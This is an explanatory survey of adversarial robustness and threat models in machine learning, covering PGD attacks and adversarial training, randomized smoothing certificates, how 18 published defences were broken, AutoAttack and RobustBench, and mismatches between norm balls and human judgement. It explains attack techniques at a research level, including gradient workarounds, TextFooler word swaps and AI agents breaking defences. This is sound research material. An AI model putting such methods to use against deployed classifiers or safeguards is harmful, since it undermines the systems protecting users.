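# Does solving adversarial robustness require a specified threat model?

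## What a threat model specifies

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep behaving correctly on inputs that someone has chosen to make it fail, which researchers call adversarial examples. The concern is older than modern neural networks. In a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to spam filters in 2004. Interest grew sharply after 2013, when two research groups independently showed how to fool neural networks by optimisation. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on the wider subject published between 2021 and July 2024.

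In computer security, a claim that a system is safe normally comes with a threat model, which states whom the system is safe against. It specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted actions and resources, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Many researchers hold that nobody can solve adversarial robustness without first specifying a threat model. Whether they are right depends on what a threat model includes and on which of several claims they are making.

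### An image and a film review

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) started with a picture that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly. They moved each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on GoogLeNet's numerical scale, in whichever direction would push the classifier towards a mistake. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon. The researchers attribute the error to tiny changes adding up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by εmn, which can be large for an image because it has many inputs.

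Words can't be changed by amounts that small. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) describes TextFooler, a program that deletes each word in turn to see which ones matter most to a classifier, then replaces those with near-synonyms until the classification changes. One review in the test data complained of characters in "impossibly contrived situations" who were "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the classifier reversed its classification of whether the review was favourable. On a sample of 1,000 film reviews, the attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%.

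Both demonstrations assume that the altered input deserves the same answer as the original. Nobody doubts this for the panda, but it is less certain for text. Human judges who labelled a sample of TextFooler's altered reviews agreed with the original labels 92% of the time. However, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) examined four word-substitution attacks in *BERT is Robust!* and concluded that 96% to 99% of the altered texts did not keep their meaning. A bad review can change in meaning and still be bad, but its original label is no longer guaranteed to be right.

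### Goal, knowledge, resources and order of play

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the label the attacker chose, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. Some errors may not matter. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the owner of a malware detector may care about malicious programs that pass as harmless but not about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

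An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box, where they know everything about the model, to black-box, where they can at most submit inputs and see the answers. The panda attack needed white-box access because it uses the model's internal gradients, while TextFooler needed only answers and confidence scores. Carlini and colleagues want evaluators to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except the key. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) says a credible threat model should grant the attacker at least knowledge of the model's architecture and training algorithm, and the ability to query it.

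An attacker's resources are mostly queries, time and money. TextFooler used an average of 126 queries per film review against the classifier above, and NIST says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000. Computing time is more contentious. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, a defence that increases the time needed to find an adversarial example from one second to ten has added no robustness, though this would be harder to accept if the search took ten years.

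It matters whether the attacker or the defender commits first. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, observe that an attacker who has to commit first is at a serious disadvantage. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed stream of inputs that the defender can sample and train on. If the defender commits first, the attacker can study the finished model and design an adaptive attack, one made to defeat that defence. Several papers on detecting adversarial examples left unclear which side committed first, and later attacks broke many of the detectors.

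### Perturbation sets and robust risk

Permitted actions usually take a mathematical form. For each input x, the perturbation set U(x) holds every altered version of x that the attacker may submit. A common choice for images is a norm ball, which contains everything within a fixed mathematical distance of x, such as every image in which no pixel value has moved by more than 8/255. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, use U(x) to define the robust risk of a classifier h:

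R(h) = E over (x, y) from D of [ sup over z in U(x) of 1{h(z) ≠ y} ]

Here D is the source of ordinary data, x is an input from it, and y is the correct label of x. An altered input is written z, and h(z) is the label the classifier gives it. 1{h(z) ≠ y} equals 1 if that label differs from y and 0 if it matches. The sup is the largest value over the whole set, so it equals 1 if the classifier mislabels even one z. E averages these worst cases over the data.

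For example, a refrigerator monitor might report "warm" for readings of 5 degrees or more and "cold" for anything lower. Its data consist of three equally likely readings, and an attacker may shift a reading by up to one degree.

| Reading x | Correct label y | U(x) | Worst answer in U(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cold | 1 to 3 | cold | 0 |
| 4.5 | cold | 3.5 to 5.5 | warm, for instance at 5.2 | 1 |
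| 8 | warm | 7 to 9 | warm | 0 |

The monitor labels all three original readings correctly, so its clean accuracy is 100%. Its robust risk is (0 + 1 + 0)/3, or one third, and its robust accuracy is two thirds. The same monitor has a robust risk of 0 if the attacker can shift readings by only 0.4 degrees, and 1 if the limit is 4 degrees.

### What counts as a wrong response

The calculation assumed that the correct label for an altered reading is the label of the original one. If the attacker tampered with the thermometer, the refrigerator is still at 4.5 degrees and "warm" is a mistake. If the attacker instead propped the door open and the refrigerator really did reach 5.2 degrees, "warm" is correct. The attacker can produce the same readings in both cases, but the standard of correctness is different.

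Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found this ambiguity throughout the research literature. Some definitions compare the classifier's answer on the altered input with its own answer on the original. Others compare it with the true label of the original, as the formula above does, or with the true label of the altered input. These definitions can give very different results. A monitor that always reports "warm" never changes its answer, so it is perfectly robust by the first comparison even though it is wrong about two of the three readings. The definitions agree when the classifier is right on the original inputs and no permitted change alters the true label.

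When a permitted change alters the correct label, even a perfect classifier can count as non-robust. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a parity function, whose label depends on whether certain bits of the input add up to an odd or even number. Flipping any one of those bits changes the correct label. If predictions are still judged against the original label, the true function itself has a robust risk of 1, the worst possible score.

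Both groups therefore prefer to judge an answer against the correct label for the altered input. Someone has to know that label, but a test set supplies labels only for the inputs in it. Norm balls became popular partly because they avoid this problem. Gilmer and colleagues describe the ball as a device for label propagation. Any point close enough to a labelled example is given the same label, so a computer can score the answer without human judgment. A norm ball thus limits what the attacker may submit and also determines what counts as a wrong response. A threat model has to do both, but it need not use the same object for each.

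### Five kinds of attacker action

Outside the laboratory, attackers' options seldom look like norm balls. Gilmer and colleagues sort them into five kinds.

Under the tightest constraint, indistinguishable change, the attacker receives an input they did not choose and may alter it only in ways no human could detect. The panda image fits this constraint. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to work this way and found no compelling case. A driver who wants to evade traffic cameras comes fairly close, because they have some reason to keep the number plate looking normal in case the police stop the car. But sprays sold to overexpose the photograph would be simpler and need no machine learning. Similarly, an attacker could knock over the stop sign that features in many papers instead of subtly altering it.

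A content-preserving change can be as obvious as the attacker likes, as long as it keeps the content intact. For example, people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to get past software that matches their video against the original, and their viewers put up with the result.

An attacker who needs only a non-suspicious input no longer starts from a given example. They may construct anything that a human onlooker would take for genuine, such as a disguise that gets a banned person past both a face-recognition camera and the guards. NIST reports a similar case in which, according to US federal prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me, an identity-checking service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Under Gilmer and colleagues' scheme, the attack would count as unconstrained if no person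 was watching.

A content-constrained input must carry some payload. For example, spam has to advertise something and malware has to run. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation.

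An unconstrained input can be anything. For example, a thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold anything up to the camera. Gilmer and colleagues cite a successful attack on the iPhone X's face recognition.

The last three kinds have no original x, so the set of permitted inputs cannot be a neighbourhood around one. They can still have a standard of correctness, since spam is spam however the sender words it, and the phone should stay locked whatever the thief presents. For language models, both the limit on inputs and the standard of correctness can be missing. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers almost always leave the attacker's prompt unlimited and that "harmful" output has no formal definition.

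### Three readings of the claim

People who say that robustness requires a threat model may mean that the word "robustness" is undefined without one (the meaning reading), that nobody can measure robustness without one (the measurement reading), or that nobody can achieve it without one (the method reading). Different evidence is relevant to each reading.

On the meaning reading, "this classifier is robust" is incomplete in the same way as "this bridge is strong enough". The refrigerator monitor supports this reading, since its robust risk was 0, one third or 1 depending on a limit that is not a property of the monitor. A definition that placed no limit on the attacker's inputs and still separated better systems from worse ones would count against the reading. One candidate is to treat as a failure any input that people label clearly and the model gets wrong. A defender of the reading can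 fairly answer that this definition still fixes a standard of correctness, which is half of a threat model. But that answer retreats from the claim that robustness needs a perturbation set to the weaker claim that it needs a rule for what counts as wrong. The candidate definition, if it works, is a counterexample only to the stronger claim.

Carlini and colleagues give the classic statement of the measurement reading: without a threat model, claims for a defence are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". The defender can dismiss every successful attack as out of scope, or the attacker can win by painting over the whole image. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) takes the same position on attack success rates, the share of attempts that succeed, and adds that nobody can directly compare rates obtained under different threat models. A test would count against this reading if it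 stated no limits on the attacker, ranked systems in the same order when different teams ran it, and predicted which systems would fail under attacks that nobody had listed. As a step toward such a test, Gilmer and colleagues propose keeping whole families of content-preserving changes out of training and testing the model on those. A sceptic will reply that whoever picks the families has indirectly specified a threat model. Even with a written threat model, measurement is hard. Computing robust risk exactly for a norm ball is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case, and three papers together showed that 18 published defences were weaker than their inventors had reported.

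The method reading concerns how people build robust systems, and it could be false even if the other two readings are true. An engineer might build a system with no threat model in mind, and an evaluator might write one afterwards and find that the system meets it. Existing practice favours the method reading. Montasser and colleagues note that almost all earlier work begins by specifying U. Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked examples, requires an attack program written for U. A certificate, which proves that a model's answer stays the same throughout U(x), requires a definition of that set.

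A learning procedure that achieves low robust risk without receiving U would count against the method reading. Montasser and colleagues study several such procedures. In one, the learner can query a perfect attack oracle. This program takes a classifier and a labelled example, and either returns an altered input that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. The learner never sees U, but they point out that whoever writes the oracle has to build U into it. In another, the learner observes a real attacker and updates its classifier after each successful attack, so it discovers the perturbation set one member at a time. Defenders of the method reading have to say whether a set discovered this way counts as specified.

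## What a fixed perturbation set makes possible

Most researchers avoid that question by specifying U(x) in advance, usually as a norm ball. They can then score a classifier without human judges, train it on the perturbed inputs it handles worst, prove that some of its answers don't change anywhere in U(x), and disprove other people's robustness claims. These benefits are the best practical argument for specifying a threat model, although they don't show that it is the only way to get them.

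### Scoring without human judges

A norm ball gives every altered image the label of the original, which saves a great deal of labeling by hand. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took five test images and searched for an adversarial version of each from 100,000 random starting points. Nobody had to label any of the resulting half a million images. Gilmer and colleagues, one of whom was Goodfellow, recall that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy originally wanted a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones.

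Every image in the ball keeps the original label only if the ball is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may change each one by up to 0.5, they can turn every image into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier can do better than guess. Mądry and colleagues used this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7. The stated limit was enough to show the figure was unreliable, so they didn't need to attack the model.

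### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to reduce its average loss L, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker alter each image first:

min over θ of E over (x, y) from D of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, so U(x) contains x + δ for every δ in S. The expression in the brackets is close to the robust risk defined earlier, but it replaces the count of errors with a graded loss whose slope a computer can follow. The part inside the brackets is the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the part outside is the defender's search for weights that keep that damage small.

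Finding the most damaging change exactly is too hard for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step has the form

next x = Π [ current x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) ]

where α is the step size and Π is a projection that returns any image outside U(x) to the nearest point inside it.

For example, a pixel value might be 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with a limit of 8 and a step size of 2. The program starts from a random value between 92 and 108, say 103. It then computes the gradient, which shows whether the loss would rise or fall if this value went up. If the loss would rise, the program adds 2 to get 105, and otherwise it subtracts 2. It updates all the other pixel values in the same way at the same time, then computes a new gradient for the altered image. If the direction stays the same, the pixel goes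 to 107 and then to 109, which is over the limit, so the projection puts it back to 108. After seven steps, the program trains the network on the altered image with its original label, adjusting the weights to reduce the loss. It repeats this process for each batch of training images.

This procedure uses the perturbation set as the range for the random start and the boundary for the projection. Without it, the program could keep changing a picture of a cat until it no longer showed a cat, and would then train the network to label the result a cat.

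Mądry and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture trained in the ordinary way. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, their robust network kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, even though each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

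The results depended on both the strength of the training attack and the size of the network. Networks trained on one-step attacks with larger perturbation limits learned to handle those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every image in the same class.

If the loss were small everywhere in U(x), no permitted attack could succeed. PGD can't establish this, because it finds a damaging change without showing that it is the worst one. Mądry and colleagues argue that PGD comes close to finding the worst one. Their 100,000 searches around each image ended in many different places but at very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will do much better, but accept that isolated, more damaging points may exist.

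### A proof from random noise

A certificate covers every attack inside the perturbation set, including those nobody has invented yet. By 2019, exact certification methods had not scaled beyond networks of moderate size. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) analysed randomized smoothing, a technique that works with any classifier.

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, out of an existing one, f. To classify an image x, it makes many copies of x, adds random noise to each, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian, meaning that each pixel value shifts by a random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Suppose f gives the most common answer with probability p, where p is more than half. Then g gives that same answer for every image closer to x than

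R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the centre, with a share p of the area under the curve to its left. Distance means L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and f labels 90% of the noisy copies "cat". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so R is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. Changing one pixel value by 163 of its 255 levels moves the image about that far, as does changing 100 values by 16 each. If the total change is smaller than R, g still outputs "cat".

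The proof relies on finding the worst f that fits the known facts. When an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and g changes its answer only if "cat" loses its majority. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst f, the one that loses "cat" answers fastest, has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, with 90% of the original cloud on the "cat" side. In the example, this boundary is 0.64 away from x. If the attacker moves the image 0.3 towards it, 75% of the cloud is still on the "cat" side. At 0.64 the cloud is evenly split, and at 0.8 38% is on the "cat" side. Because "cat" keeps its majority up to 0.64 even with this f, it does so with every other f that has the same 90%.

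The bound is also tight. For any change longer than R, some f with the same value of p would make g's answer change. So p alone is not enough to certify any set that contains the ball and more.

In practice p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues ran f on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used a cautious lower bound for p, which left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They report these results for 500 test images, choosing the best noise level for each radius:

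| L2 radius | Correct and certified | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger radii possible but also makes the images harder to recognise. When the vote is close, the program abstains, and an attacker can sometimes force it to abstain with a change slightly shorter than R. The certificate therefore rules out a wrong answer within the radius but doesn't ensure that the user gets an answer. The threat model has to specify whether a forced abstention counts as a successful attack.

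Randomized smoothing complicates the method reading, the view that nobody can build a robust system without a threat model. Adversarial training needs a limit on perturbations from the start. Cohen and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise images with Gaussian noise added, then used the mathematics of that noise to guarantee robustness within an L2 ball whose radius varies by image. An engineer could follow this recipe without having a perturbation set in mind. However, choosing Gaussian noise amounts to choosing an L2 ball, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside it.

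Certificates also depend on the correctness of the software that issues them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) cites a test suite that revealed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

### How 18 defences failed

The 18 defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than reported were ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, a training technique called defensive distillation, and seven methods from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The conference papers show most clearly what a written threat model contributes. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine accepted methods whose inventors claimed, without proof, that the methods could withstand white-box attackers. New attacks that stayed within each paper's own threat model defeated six of the methods completely and one partly.

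All seven defences had made gradients hard to use without making the classifier much more robust. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the string 1111110000. Small changes to the pixel usually leave the string unchanged and occasionally flip a digit, so PGD has no slope to follow. The attackers used the real encoding to compute the network's output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough for the attack to work. For defences that altered the image at random, the attackers averaged the gradient over many random draws, a kind of attack that one team of defenders had dismissed as "computationally impossible".

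| Defence | Obstacle to the gradient | Accuracy its inventors reported | Accuracy after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Sudden jumps | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from clean patches | Sudden jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans an image before classifying it | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

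Adversarial training withstood the attacks. The attackers could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network below 47%, about what its inventors had reported. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had made networks less robust than adversarial training alone.

These refutations were convincing because the attackers stayed within each defence's threat model. They note that it is often easy to find a barely visible adversarial change outside the threat model, but a defender can dismiss such a result. They recommend claims as specific as "90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access". A defender who makes such a claim has to rule out every attack method within those limits, because a single successful one refutes it.

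Written limits also make it possible to spot errors without a new attack. An attacker with more freedom or knowledge can always imitate one with less, so a defence can't really be safer against the stronger attacker. Gilmer and colleagues call a result that suggests otherwise a hardness inversion. The thermometer paper contained one, reporting 80% accuracy against white-box attacks and only 67% against black-box attacks, which meant the white-box attack had been too weak.

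Detectors are a less clear-cut case. Many of those papers did not specify whether the attacker acts before or after the detector is fixed. When an attack designed around the finished detector succeeded, the detector's inventors could reply that they had never claimed it would withstand one. The experiments were sound, yet people could still disagree about what they had measured, which supports the view that measuring robustness requires a specified threat model.

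Defences have continued to fail in similar ways. Talluri describes 2025 work on diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean a picture before classification. The defence's apparent robustness collapsed once researchers computed the gradients correctly. Attackers can also give AI agents part of the work of breaking defences, since a program can check whether an altered image is within the limit and misclassified. In another 2025 study that Talluri cites, the most successful agent broke 75% of defences set as exercises but 13% of those in real research code. Those figures predate the current generation of models.

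### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for each defence takes time, and the result may depend on the attacker's skill. Croce and Hein tried to make a reliable minimum test in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). Their program, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classification, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. A classifier gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. The settings are the same for every model, so a defender can't improve a score by tuning the attack badly. Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 models and found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often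 by more than ten percentage points.

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues then built a public leaderboard, described in *RobustBench* (2020), that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at a stated limit on perturbation size. A model's score drops if someone submits a more successful attack. The organisers exclude some kinds of defence, including those that merely obstruct gradients, because a fixed set of attacks would overrate them. They accept that custom attacks are valuable but say that nobody can standardise them.

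The leaderboard made old claims easy to compare. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed Mądry and colleagues' approach at 44.04% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than two points below the figure they reported in 2017. The best model at the time reached 65.87%, while four other published defences scored between 0% and 1.4%. An undefended network had 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy.

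A score under AutoAttack is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may lower it. Talluri cites an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defences. The leaderboard gives researchers a common, repeatable measurement, but not the guarantee that a certificate provides.

### Specified and still unsolved

Specifying the perturbation set has not been enough to solve CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255, even though the images are tiny, there are only ten classes, and researchers have worked on the problem since 2017. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects 98 models for this problem from RobustBench. The most robust has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so an attacker who stays within the limit can make it fail on about a quarter of the test images. One of the paper's chart captions puts the top robust accuracy at 64%, but that can't be right, because RobustBench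 already listed a higher score in 2020. The newest models in the collection date from 2024, so someone may have beaten 75.28% since.

Robust accuracy is lower on harder image datasets. The 38 models for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, average 32% at the same perturbation limit. ImageNet models average 47%, but with a limit half as large.

Making a classifier robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is right on 99.5% of these images, and the most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on them. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design, the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

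Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking how common attacks would have to be before a defence was worth its drawbacks. If we assume that the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's figures has no resistance to attacks, like the ordinary network on RobustBench, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. A photo-sorting service would probably be better off with the ordinary classifier, while a content filter under constant attack might not be. The perturbation set alone can't settle this choice, because it describes what an attacker may do but not how often attacks happen.

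A good score applies only to the perturbation set it was measured on. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), results for a small network design trained with a two-step version of PGD fall from 43% at 8/255 to 29% at 12/255, 19% at 16/255 and 4% at 32/255. Changing the shape of the set can lower the score just as much. The 20 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for L2 attacks average 76% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tested one L2-robust model against attackers who could change only 20 pixels, but could change them drastically. Several of the attacks reduced its accuracy to between 6% and 14%.

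Gilmer and colleagues made the same point with Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, which nobody had broken within its stated limit. When they changed only the background of each image, leaving the digit readable, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a single line across the image at a random angle, without using any knowledge of the network, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

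## How well a norm ball stands in for unchanged meaning

People want a classifier to keep its answer when a change to the input doesn't affect the correct answer. A norm ball is only a proxy for such changes. It leaves out many harmless ones, such as the lines and altered backgrounds that defeated Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network but left the digits readable. If the ball is large enough, it also includes some changes that alter the correct answer.

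### Harmless changes outside the ball

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. If an attacker shifts every value by 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, the L2 size of the change is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Turning one black pixel white changes three values by 1 each, which has nearly the same L2 size, at √3, or about 1.73. Neither change would stop a person from recognising a horse in the photograph. But a limit of 8/255 per value allows the faint shift across the whole picture and rules out the single white pixel, whose values change by about 32 times the limit.

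Moving the picture sideways is a bigger problem. Gilmer and colleagues point out that people would barely notice a one-pixel shift, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms. If the left half of a picture is black and the right half is white, moving everything one pixel to the right turns a column of 32 white pixels black. The L2 size of this change is √96, or about 9.8, nearly 20 times the radius of 0.5 in Bunzel's figures for L2 attacks.

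Enlarging the ball to include this shift would also let an attacker change all 3,072 values by 45/255, which is too much to guarantee that the image keeps its meaning. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which changes of only 25/255 reliably misled people labelling CIFAR-10 images.

Gilmer and colleagues had the same difficulty with MNIST when they let the attacker alter the background, defined as anything more than two pixels away from the bright strokes of the digit. The resulting images were so far from the originals that any norm ball large enough to include them would also contain images of other digits.

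### Changes of meaning inside the ball

A classifier is too sensitive if it changes its answer when the correct answer stays the same, and too invariant if it keeps its answer when the correct answer changes. Adversarial training on a norm ball protects only against excessive sensitivity. If the ball around an image of a 3 contains an image that people read as a 5, the classifier has to label that second image a 3 to count as robust.

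Tramèr and colleagues looked for such images in MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide changes to the original within the limit. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit.

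| Largest change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Altered by | Share that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The results at 0.3 cast doubt on whether the 89.3% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network at that limit is a success. If an attacker can make people see a different digit in 21% of the images, a classifier that always agreed with people would score at most 79%, because the benchmark still uses the original labels. The sample was small, so the size of the gap between the two scores is uncertain.

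Certificates have the same weakness. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that was certified to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4. On the program's 100 altered images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-altered images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was valid, but it only guaranteed that the answer would stay the same, and for many of these images the answer should have changed. Diochnos and colleagues found that researchers are inconsistent about whether they score against the original label or the correct label for the altered input. On the program's images, that choice changes the network's measured accuracy by 33 percentage points.

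Robust training made this problem worse. On images that the program made with a limit of 0.3 and that people read as a new digit, an ordinary network agreed with people 33% of the time, and a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method never did. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one on such images.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal this excessive invariance because MNIST digits are centred and tidy, and the data may contain nothing like the altered images. A network can therefore rely on shortcuts, such as Tramèr and colleagues' example of counting bright pixels. The count is presumably a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is fairly informative in MNIST and robust to changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the robust networks closer to human judgement, but those trained with large perturbation limits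 still did worse than the ordinary network.

### The ceiling on CIFAR-10

The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 is far smaller than 0.3, so it ought to be safer. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked why robust accuracy at this limit was still barely above 70%, and whether more computing power would help. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images. They then fitted several curves to the results, including one of the form

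loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. B and E also depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. Even with perfectly realistic images, the remaining loss corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

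The curves helped Bartoldson and colleagues choose a more efficient combination of network and dataset size, which reached 73.71%, a record at the time. They also implied that reaching human-level performance with these methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end AI chips. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations. An extrapolation this long is very uncertain, and a better training method could change both the computation required and the highest achievable accuracy.

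To find out why the curves level off near 90%, three of the researchers and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the team's best network got wrong. Assuming people would also correctly label the 7,371 images that the network got right, average human accuracy on the attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost the same as the level where the curves flatten. The researchers conclude that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original labels.

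The researchers' own count of such images is lower, at 727, or 7.3% of the test set. They treated an image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Some of the other human errors were probably ordinary mistakes on tiny photographs, since estimated human accuracy is still only 96.46% after removing the invalid images. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, so the attack had in effect produced a picture of something else.

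These figures come from very few raters, all of whom were either members of the research team or AI models. They could also understate the problem, because the attacks were designed to fool the network and nobody searched the other images for changes that would mislead people. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. The faulty limit therefore explains some of the shortfall on CIFAR-10, but most of the network's errors were on images that people could still label.

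### Combining several balls

A threat model can include more harmless changes by joining several perturbation sets. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, let the attacker pick the most damaging type of change for each image. They trained networks against this attacker by running every attack on each training image and keeping the result with the highest loss.

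One CIFAR-10 experiment used two types of attack, one that could change each value by at most 4/255 and one with an L1 limit, which caps the sum of all the changes. Networks trained against only one type were 71.0% (per-value) and 66.2% (L1) accurate against that type. The best jointly trained network was 61.1% accurate against an attacker who could use either type, compared with 16.4% for the network trained only on the per-value limit. Joint training therefore helped a great deal against this attacker, but it reduced robustness to each type somewhat.

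On MNIST, joint training against three norms gave only about 50% accuracy. The training had partly masked the network's gradients instead of making it robust, and many earlier defences failed for the same reason.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that no training method can avoid this trade-off on a simple task where the label is +1 or −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, while many weak features are very noisy and only slightly correlated with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.02 when the label is +1 and −0.02 when it is −1. An attacker who can move every feature by 0.04 can reverse the averages of all the weak features but can hardly affect the strong one. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from −1 to +1 but can hardly affect the total of the weak ones.

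When the first attacker alters an example labelled +1, or the second alters one labelled −1, the altered example's strong feature usually points to +1 and its weak features lean towards −1. The two kinds of altered example follow exactly the same pattern but need opposite answers, so any classifier's average error against the two attackers is at least 50%, no better than guessing. The theorem shows that two kinds of robustness may be impossible to combine even when each is achievable separately, though it doesn't prove that real images, which are more complicated, have the same conflict.

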